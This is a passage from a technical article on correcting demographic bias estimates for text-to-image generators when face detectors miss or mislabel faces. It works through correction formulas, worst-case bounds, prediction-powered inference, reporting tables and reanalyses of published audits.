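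If every image shows one person, the corrected numbers should add up to the number of images generated. Here they add up to 1,200, so if the generator returned 1,500 images, at least one detection rate is wrong for these pictures. A matching total doesn't prove that the rates are right, since errors in the two rates can offset each other.

The detection rates have their own sampling error. If the auditor estimated them from 200 women and 200 men, this error alone adds about 2.3 points of uncertainty in either direction to the corrected share. Generating more images for the main audit doesn't reduce it.

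Dividing by detection rates corrects for missed faces but not for wrong labels. Epidemiologists face the second problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to gender labels, it is

$$p = \frac{q + a_0 - 1}{a_1 + a_0 - 1}$$

where $q$ is the reported share of women, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the fractions of women and men that the classifier labels correctly. With FairFace's accuracy in the seven-tool comparison, a reported 44.8% becomes 50%.

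A confusion matrix can handle both problems at once. It lists how often each kind of image leads to each output, with "no face" as one of the outputs. Here is a made-up example:

| What the image shows | Labelled woman | Labelled man | No face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Man | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Nobody | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the pipeline processes 1,300 images and returns 545 labels of "woman", 455 of "man" and 300 of "no face". If $W$, $M$ and $N$ are the true numbers of women, men and empty images, then

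$$\begin{aligned}
0.85W + 0.05M + 0.05N &= 545 \\
0.05W + 0.70M + 0.05N &= 455 \\
0.10W + 0.25M + 0.90N &= 300
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is 600 women, 600 men and 100 empty images, which again corrects the reported share of women from 54.5% to 50%. In this example the wrong labels nearly cancel out, so dividing by the detection rates alone would have given almost the same answer. The two answers would differ more if the classifier's errors went mostly in one direction.

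The "nobody" row matters because some pipelines label every image. Yamani and Baslyman found that 38 of their 570 images had no visible face or were too poor for a person to assign a race. DeepFace labelled 18 of the 38 white and spread the rest almost evenly over five other groups, so its "nobody" row is about 47% white and 11% for each of the others. Those 18 images added about three percentage points to the share of all images that DeepFace labelled white. With only 38 images, though, the 47% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

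The equations become unstable when two rows of the matrix are similar. If a classifier gives nearly the same mix of labels to Latino and Middle Eastern faces, a small error in the matrix can shift many people from one group to the other in the estimate, or produce a negative estimate. The method is more reliable for two genders than for FairFace's seven race groups.

### Calibration images and their poses

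To estimate these rates, the auditor needs images of people whose gender is known, and can generate them with prompts such as "a female welder" and "a male welder". Yamani and Baslyman paired their neutral prompts with versions that named a race, and generated 15 images for each combination of six races and six occupations, but they used these images for other purposes.

People still have to check that the calibration images match their prompts. If a tenth of the images generated with the word "female" show men, the detection rate for "women" is partly a rate for men. The images without a detected face especially need checking, because they determine the failure rate.

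The more serious problem, mentioned earlier, is that naming a group can change how the generator draws it. The annotator in Yamani and Baslyman's study rated images of Black, Middle Eastern and Indian workers as less relevant to the requested occupation, although an automated rating found much smaller differences. If naming a race can remove the baker's apron, naming a gender might also change a welder's pose or mask. A generator may have learned "a female welder" mostly from profiles of women in the trade that show their faces.

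Suppose that men wear closed masks in 62.5% of the images for "a welder", as in the earlier example, but in only 40% of the calibration images for "a male welder". The estimated detection rate for men is then 60%, while the true rate is 37.5%. Dividing the 30 detected men by 0.60 gives 50 men, so the corrected share of women is 20 out of 70, or 29%. That is closer to the true 20% than the uncorrected 40%, but still too high. Comparing the corrected total of 70 welders with the 100 that the generator returned would reveal the error.

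*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) demonstrates the general problem using a program that classifies pictures of clothing. The study set a limit on how far the program's error rate could differ between upright pictures and pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Under that limit, no number of labelled upright pictures was enough to measure the error rate on rotated pictures with the desired accuracy, but a mix of labelled upright and rotated pictures was enough.

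The best calibration images are therefore those from the neutral prompts. But once people have labelled a random sample of them, the auditor can use the follow-up estimate directly. Prompts that name a group are most useful when an auditor wants to reuse the same rates for many batches of images and can check them by hand only occasionally.

### Fallback detectors and labellers

An auditor can also run other software on the images in which the detector found no face, though some of the labels this adds may be wrong. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes using inferred demographic labels to estimate fairness when the real ones are unavailable, so the approach is not limited to image audits.

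The simplest fallback is a second face detector. If it finds 150 of the 300 missing faces in the main example, and the classifier labels 80 of them male, the audit has 640 men among 850 detected faces. The detected-only estimate falls from 80% to 75%, and the worst-case bounds narrow from 56–86% to 64–79%. The new bounds are valid only if the additional labels are correct, and those labels come from the most difficult faces.

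A person detector looks for bodies, so it can find someone with a covered face. Gustafson and colleagues tested a standard one, Faster R-CNN, on their FACET photographs and report that, at a minimum box overlap of 0.5, it found 98.4% of the people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. That difference would shift an even split between the two groups by only half a percentage point. A related model found 99.3% of people with stereotypically male attributes and 99.0% of those with stereotypically female ones.

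Even when a person detector finds a body, annotators can't always label it. The human annotators in the same study left perceived gender as "unknown" for 11% of the people, age for 21% and skin tone for 37%. An auditor who recovers masked figures with a person detector may therefore estimate the gender split well but learn much less about skin tone.

Some detectors accept a written description of what to find, and the choice of words can introduce a new bias. Gustafson and colleagues used one called Detic to find people by role. At the same overlap, it found 55% of the younger backpackers and 35% of the older ones, but 27% of the younger trumpeters and 46% of the older ones. A gap like the one for backpackers would make an even split between younger and older people look like 61% younger people. An auditor should ask such a detector for "a person" rather than for a role such as "a welder".

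A vision-language model can label the whole picture, but its labels for people whose faces are hidden may reflect occupational stereotypes. Suppose the model labels the 300 undetected images as 165 men, 90 women and 45 empty scenes. Adding these to the detected faces gives 725 men among 955 people, or 75.9%, but the auditor doesn't know how many of the new labels are correct.

Prediction-powered inference is a recent method for using such labels safely. Researchers let a model label everything, have people label a random sample, and use the disagreements in the sample to correct the total. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give this version for an average:

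$$\text{estimate} = \text{average model label} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{model label)}$$

The first average covers all the images, and the second covers only the hand-labelled ones. Suppose the model labels the 60 hand-labelled images as 30 men, 20 women and 10 empty scenes, while viewers label them as 24 men, 24 women and 12 empty scenes, as before. The corrected share of images showing a man is 0.55 + (0.40 − 0.50), or 45%. For women, it is 0.30 + (0.40 − 0.33), or 36.7%. The 300 images then contain an estimated 135 men and 110 women, and the overall share of men is 695/945, or 73.5%.

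This is slightly higher than the 72.3% from the hand labels alone. The model classified 55% of all 300 images as showing men but only 50% of the 60 in the random sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few men. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) makes this correction explicit by writing the estimator as the human average minus the difference between two model averages that should differ only by chance.

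Poor predictions don't bias the result, but they can make it noisier. In this example, the model's predictions improve the estimate of how many images show a man if they are wrong for fewer than about a quarter of the images. Song and colleagues also describe versions of the method that guard against losing precision.

The method has three main conditions: the hand-labelled sample must be random, the model must label every image, and the model must not have been trained on the hand-labelled images. When Song and colleagues violated the last condition using data on house prices, the intervals were too narrow. They also found that every method they tested, including ordinary analysis of the labelled cases alone, was biased when labels were missing for reasons that depended on the unseen values. An auditor who hand-labels only detected faces can therefore correct the classifier but learns nothing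 about the people whose faces were not detected.

The same step can correct the labels on detected faces. Suppose viewers check 100 random faces from the 700 and find that the classifier labeled four women as men and one man as a woman. The share of men among the detected faces falls from 80% to 77%, or 539 people. Combining this with the corrected fallback labels gives 674 men among 945 people, or 71.3%. Viewers have now checked random samples of both the detected and undetected images, so both parts of the estimate reflect what viewers see.

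Related methods could reduce the labelling further. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) is for audits where only a tiny fraction of cases are labelled, and it adjusts the model's predictions using other recorded information. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) discusses designs in which researchers use earlier labels to choose what to label next. An auditor who found that the fallback model was usually wrong about welders could label more images of welders, as long as the analysis accounts for their higher chance of selection.

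### What an audit should publish

Readers can repeat most of these calculations if the audit gives a few counts for each cell, meaning each combination of generator and prompt or group of prompts. For the two-prompt example, the minimum would look like this:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Images with a detected face | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
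| Images with a label | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Men among labelled images | 540 (90%) | 300 (30%) | 840 (52.5%) |
| Worst-case bounds on the share of men | 54–94% | 30% | 42–62% |

The table shows that all the uncertainty from missing faces comes from prompt A. A reader can also reweight the two prompts to get 60%, which isn't possible with the pooled figure alone. Detected and labelled images need separate rows because a classifier may abstain on a face that the detector found. The number of images generated must include any that the auditor discarded and replaced.

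Auditors should also report the detector, its version and its confidence threshold, and whether they dropped, replaced or force-labelled images without a detected face. If the images can show several people, auditors should explain how they counted them. If they hand-labelled some of the images without a detected face, they should publish those counts, including how many images showed nobody and how many people viewers couldn't judge.

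Even official statistics often leave out the uncertainty from missing data. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies usually publish survey results as single numbers and, as standard practice, assume that nonresponse is random after accounting for recorded characteristics. Image auditors have less excuse for omitting this uncertainty, since each bound takes only one division to calculate.

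Bounds are easier to interpret next to the ordinary variation between runs. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine items that an audit of a prediction model should disclose, and argues that every published rate needs a baseline. In tests on US census data, hiding group labels changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the reruns also drew different data. Tomar also always kept the true labels for the evaluation itself, so the result doesn't mean that missing labels are harmless when an audit has to measure the groups. An auditor of generated images can still provide a baseline by generating a second batch with new seeds and reporting how much the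 percentages change.

Some audits already publish nearly all the data needed to assess the effect of undetected faces. For example, readers can calculate bounds from the rejection rates in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. If a group made up half of the detected faces, its true share could be anywhere from 35% to 65% for Wan2.1's fearful portraits (29.1% rejected), but only 49% to 51% for the model's neutral portraits (1.8% rejected).

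## Comparing generators and debiasing methods when detection rates differ

Most audits compare two generators, two prompts, or one generator before and after a change meant to make it fairer. When the same detector processes both sides, the errors from undetected faces cancel under only one condition, and then only for some ways of measuring the difference.

### When the error cancels

Let $r$ be the detection rate for women divided by the rate for men. The observed odds for each generator are its true odds multiplied by its own $r$, so for generators A and B

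$$\frac{\text{observed odds}_A}{\text{observed odds}_B} = \frac{\text{true odds}_A}{\text{true odds}_B} \times \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

If $r_A = r_B$, the last factor is 1 and the comparison in odds is exactly right. Here are four made-up comparisons:

| | Women, true (A, B) | Detection of women and men, A | Detection of women and men, B | Women, reported (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates | 50%, 20% | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% | 55.6%, 23.8% |
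| Same ratio, lower rates for B | 50%, 20% | 100%, 80% | 50%, 40% | 55.6%, 23.8% |
| False difference | 50%, 50% | 95%, 85% | 85%, 95% | 52.8%, 47.2% |
| Hidden difference | 30%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 60% | 30%, 29.4% |

When the ratios match, generator A's odds are four times generator B's in both the true and the reported figures, even if the detector finds far fewer of B's faces. The gap in percentage points still grows slightly, from 30 in the true figures to 31.7 in the reported ones. In the false-difference row, the detector finds 90% of the people from each generator, so an auditor who compared only the overall detection rates would see nothing wrong. In the last row, 40% of the men in generator B's images have hidden faces, which conceals that B draws a third fewer women.

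If the ratio between the detection rates for men and women is the same for every generator, an audit ranks the generators correctly by their share of women, but it can still misrank them by how close they are to 50:50. Suppose 55% of the people in one generator's images are men, compared with 46% in another's, and the detector finds all of the women and 80% of the men from both. The audit reports 49.4% and 40.5% men, so the first generator appears almost balanced even though it is more skewed than the second.

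Using the same detector for both sides doesn't guarantee equal ratios, because $r$ also depends on how each generator draws women and men. The ratios should be nearly equal for two batches from the same generator and prompt, but they may differ if two generators frame people differently or a prompt makes people cover their faces.

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* reports both outcomes in its comparison of seven tools, although for bias scores rather than odds. CLIP-Prob, the strict confidence filter, overstated the scores of SDXL and SD3 by almost the same proportion (9.04% and 8.77%), so the gap between them was 0.026, close to the 0.022 in the human labels. Its error for Dreamlike was much larger, which erased a true gap of 0.099 between Dreamlike and SD3 and put Dreamlike ahead of SD3.

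### Ranking three generators

The human labels from the same study show how far missing labels can affect a ranking. Assigning each generator's unlabelled images all to women, and then all to men, gives worst-case bounds:

| Generator | Men among labelled images | Bounds on men among all images |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 84.2% | 68.8–87.1% |
| SD3 | 78.4% | 72.8–80.0% |
| Dreamlike | 55.5% | 48.9–60.9% |

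Dreamlike has the lowest share of men. Its share is at least 8 points below SDXL's and at least 12 points below SD3's, and the margin of sampling error for such differences is about 3 points. The bounds are too wide to rank the other two, since SDXL's share could be anywhere from 11.2 points below SD3's to 14.3 points above it.

SDXL probably generates more men than SD3. If the unlabelled images from both generators had the same share of men, SDXL would have more men whenever that share exceeded 36%. Men make up far more than 36% of the labelled images, though the unlabelled ones could be different. Only 366 images from SDXL and 144 from SD3 lack a label, so checking them by eye would take little work and could narrow the range of possible results, except for images where no viewer can tell whether the person is a man.

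These bounds count each image once, by its main subject. If the audit is meant to cover all depicted people, group pictures can push the true share outside the bounds. For example, if the unlabelled SDXL images all showed women, and 100 of them showed five women each, men would be only 57% of the people in SDXL's images.

The study's bias score also differs from the overall share of men because it averages the size of the skew across prompts. Dreamlike is fairly balanced overall partly because its skews offset each other. It drew only men as programmers and only women as real estate agents, and both prompts count as completely biased.

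Missing labels affect that score more. If a prompt has a male-female difference of $b$ among its labelled images and a fraction $m$ of its images have no label, the difference across all of its images lies between

$$(1-m)\,b - m \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,b + m$$

The missing labels can therefore raise the prompt's bias score by at most $m$ or lower it by at most $2m$. SD3's average score across the prompts, 0.730, could be as low as 0.59, and Dreamlike's, 0.631, could be as high as 0.75. These limits don't establish that Dreamlike is less biased than SD3, even on the study's own measure. They are loose, and knowing the number of unlabelled images for each prompt would tighten them.

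Some prompts still allow a firm comparison. For "lawyer", SDXL's difference is +0.90 and Dreamlike's is −0.80. With 20 images per prompt, +0.90 is possible only if all 20 had labels, with 19 men and one woman. A difference of −0.80 means either two men and 18 women or, if only ten images had labels, one man and nine women. Even if the ten unlabeled images all showed men, Dreamlike's lawyers would be 55% men, compared with 95% for SDXL.

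### Testing the emotion findings

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* mainly compares prompts. Across eight generators, 57.6% of the faces for the neutral prompt were male, compared with 73.3% for "fearful" and 95.4% for "angry". The researchers conclude that negative emotion words make generators draw more men, more white people and older people.

They argue that comparing each emotion with the neutral prompt reduces the effect of classifier errors that stay the same across prompts. This is mostly right. If the classifier labels a fraction $a_1$ of women and $a_0$ of men correctly under both prompts, the reported difference in the share of women is the true difference multiplied by $a_1 + a_0 - 1$. Stable errors therefore shrink a difference but can't create one. When prompts specified the person's gender, FairFace labelled at least 97% of the women and essentially all of the men correctly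 under every emotion, so the shrinkage is at most about 3%.

The argument doesn't extend to missing faces, because the average rejection rate differed between prompts. It was about 0.4% for the neutral prompt and 7.5% for "fearful". The accuracy check also covers only detected faces.

Readers can instead test the findings by bounding how much the rejected images could change them. If each rejected image shows one person, the missing images can change an emotion's pooled share of men by no more than that emotion's average rejection rate. They can change the difference from neutral by no more than the sum of the emotion's and neutral's rates, which is about 8 percentage points for fear. The same limit applies to total variation distance, which the researchers averaged over generators and over gender, race and age to rank the emotions.

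| Emotion | Men | Change from neutral, in points | Change in the worst case | Average distance from neutral | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 95.4% | +37.9 | +34.2 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | +33.2 | +31.8 | 0.38 | 0.36–0.39 |
| Surprised | 79.5% | +22.0 | +21.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sad | 73.9% | +16.3 | +14.4 | 0.24 | 0.22–0.25 |
| Fearful | 73.3% | +15.8 | +7.9 | 0.31 | 0.24–0.39 |
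| Happy | 57.7% | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.17 | 0.16–0.17 |

The central finding, that all four negative emotions raise the share of men, holds even if every person missing from the images for those emotions was a woman and every person missing from the neutral images was a man. In that case, half of the increase for fear would remain, and sampling error is only about 1.5 points. The shifts towards white and middle-aged faces also hold. For fear, the white share rose by 32.7 points and the share aged 40–59 by 13.5, both well above the 8-point limit.

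Some of the finer claims about fear are less secure:

- **Its rank.** By average distance, anger has the largest effect and happiness the smallest, whatever the missing images show. Fear is third in the published ranking but could be anywhere from second to fifth.
- **Fear compared with surprise.** The researchers note that surprise produced a higher share of men than either sadness or fear. The bounds confirm this for sadness, but the true share for fear could be as high as 80.8%.
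- **Fewer young adults.** The share aged 20–39 fell by 5.0 points, which the missing people could reverse.
- **Fewer Black people.** The Black share fell from 8.0% to 3.9%. More than half of the missing people would have to be Black to cancel this drop, so the finding is probably right, but the bounds don't prove it.

The 8-point limit can also be too cautious. People aged 60 and over rose from 0.5% of neutral faces to 2.5% of fearful ones. This 2-point increase is below the limit, but it is real if FairFace's age labels are right. Adding the missing people back would not remove the older faces that the detector already found. No generator lost more than 29.1% of its fearful images, so the true share is at least 1.8% for fear and at most 0.9% for neutral.

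Results for single generators are weaker. For Wan2.1, the missing images could change the difference in the share of men between fearful and neutral faces by up to 31 percentage points. Men made up 52.8% of its neutral faces, so they would have to make up at least 76% of its detected fearful faces to prove an increase. The study's tables don't give the share of men for each generator and emotion.

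For Stable Diffusion 3.5, no result could prove that fear increases the share of men. Men were already 82.8% of its neutral faces, and the detector rejected 20.7% of its fearful images. Even if every detected fearful face were male, the true share could be as low as 79.3%.

### Fairness scores as targets

Developers also use fairness scores to choose between settings or to train a generator. Any weakness in the score then matters more, because both uses favor whatever raises the score.

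Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, selected settings this way. Their method doesn't retrain the generator. It edits the list of numbers that represents the prompt, removing the directions that distinguish demographic groups, and then adds some controlled random variation. They generated 12 images for each occupation, used DeepFace to detect and count the members of each group, and scored the result with

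$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |p_i - \frac{1}{k}|}{2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $k$ is the number of groups. The score is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one group appears. For two genders, it is simply twice the share of the smaller group. Fu and colleagues tuned every method on 20 occupations to maximise the average of this score, a measure of how well the image matches the prompt and a measure of visual quality. They then tested the methods on 100 other occupations.

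The paper's main text doesn't explain what happens to an image in which DeepFace finds no face, and the choice of rule could matter a lot. Suppose a generator draws 80 men and 20 women for a prompt, all with visible faces. A new setting turns 40 of the men away from the viewer and changes nothing else.

| Rule for images without a detected face | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.40 | 0.67 |
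| Force a label, split evenly between women and men | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Force the label "man" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ignore them, then multiply the score by the detection rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the rule ignores images with no detected face, hiding members of the larger group raises the score. Forcing a label onto those images can raise it further, because this adds women to the count who aren't in the pictures. Forced labels can also raise a race score. Suppose a generator drew only white people, and a fifth of its images had no readable face. If DeepFace labelled only about 47% of that fifth white, as in Yamani and Baslyman's study, the six-group score would rise from 0 to 0.13.

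Multiplying by the detection rate removes this incentive. With two groups and one person per image, the result is twice the number of detected faces in the smaller group, divided by the number of images generated, and hiding a face can never increase it. However, the rule rewards close-ups. A generator could raise its score by producing portraits of welders instead of images of them at work, which might be less useful to someone who wanted a picture of welding.

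A change in framing can also make a real improvement look like a failure. If a debiasing method raised every mask in the earlier welder example and increased the true share of women from 20% to 30%, women's share of the detected faces would drop from 40% to 30%. A score that ignores images without a detected face would then fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

How much a process exploits undetected faces depends on how it uses the score. Tuning picks the highest-scoring setting, even if it scores well only because some faces go undetected. Training usually adjusts the generator through the classifier's output on each face. Shen and colleagues fine-tune the part of the generator that encodes the prompt, using a loss that pushes the demographic mix towards a target. If such a loss ignores images without a detected face, those images provide no training signal, so the generator isn't directly rewarded for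 producing undetected faces, though it could still learn to do so as a side effect. A loss that treated a missing face as neutral would be riskier, because when there were too many men, an undetected man would be penalised less than a detected one.

Losing faces at random, however, lowers a balanced generator's score, because the sample is smaller. If Fu and colleagues scored each occupation separately, a generator that chose men and women with equal probability would average about 0.77 with 12 detected faces and 0.69 with six. Undetected faces therefore raise a setting's score only if the detector misses the larger group much more often than the smaller one.

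Undetected faces are unlikely to explain the large gains in *FairImagen*. The gender score rose from 0.167 for the unmodified generator to 0.56. If these averages came from one typical prompt, the smaller group's share would have risen from about 8% to 28%. Missed detections alone could produce that change only if, under the new setting, the detector missed about three-quarters of the larger group's faces and none of the smaller group's.

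The ranking of the debiasing methods is much more sensitive to differences in detection. CDA, a rival method that adds copies of prompts with the gendered words swapped, scored 0.547. By the same rough calculation, FairImagen's lead over CDA would disappear if the ratio of the smaller group's detection rate to the larger group's were 3% higher for FairImagen's images than for CDA's.

The ratios could plausibly differ. Fu and colleagues found that keeping fewer dimensions of the prompt's representation tended to improve fairness but reduced image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. When they corrected for gender and race together, the pictures for "CEO" also varied more in background and style. These changes could affect how many faces DeepFace finds, but the main results don't include face counts, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. Wan2.1's fearful portraits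 show that changing the prompt can hide faces, and CLIP-Prob's results show that abstention can help to reverse a ranking, but neither case involved a generator tuned to a fairness score.

A different weakness of such targets does have direct evidence. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, used a language model to write natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender, and steered it towards prompts that made an image generator draw mostly men or mostly women. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it, one using Shen and colleagues' method and the other using DiffLens, which intervenes while the image is being generated. The table gives the average share of men:

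| Prompts | Original | Shen and colleagues' method | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prompts written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, no steering | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, steered strongly towards men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The version that looked balanced on ordinary occupation prompts still produced 76% men on the steered ones. Small changes in wording had large effects. For example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A phrase like this might also make the people in the images look down, so the detection ratio could change along with the gender mix.

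An auditor can check whether a debiasing method raised a group's share by comparing the lowest possible share afterwards with the highest possible share before. Suppose the detector found a face in 98 of every 100 images before debiasing, and 20% of those faces were women's. Afterwards it found a face in only 70 of every 100, and 40% were women's. The true share of women was at most 21.6% before and at least 28% afterwards, so it rose. If the detector had found only 50 faces afterwards, again with 40% women's, the lowest possible share would be 20%, and the auditor would have to label some of the images with no detected face by hand before claiming an improvement.
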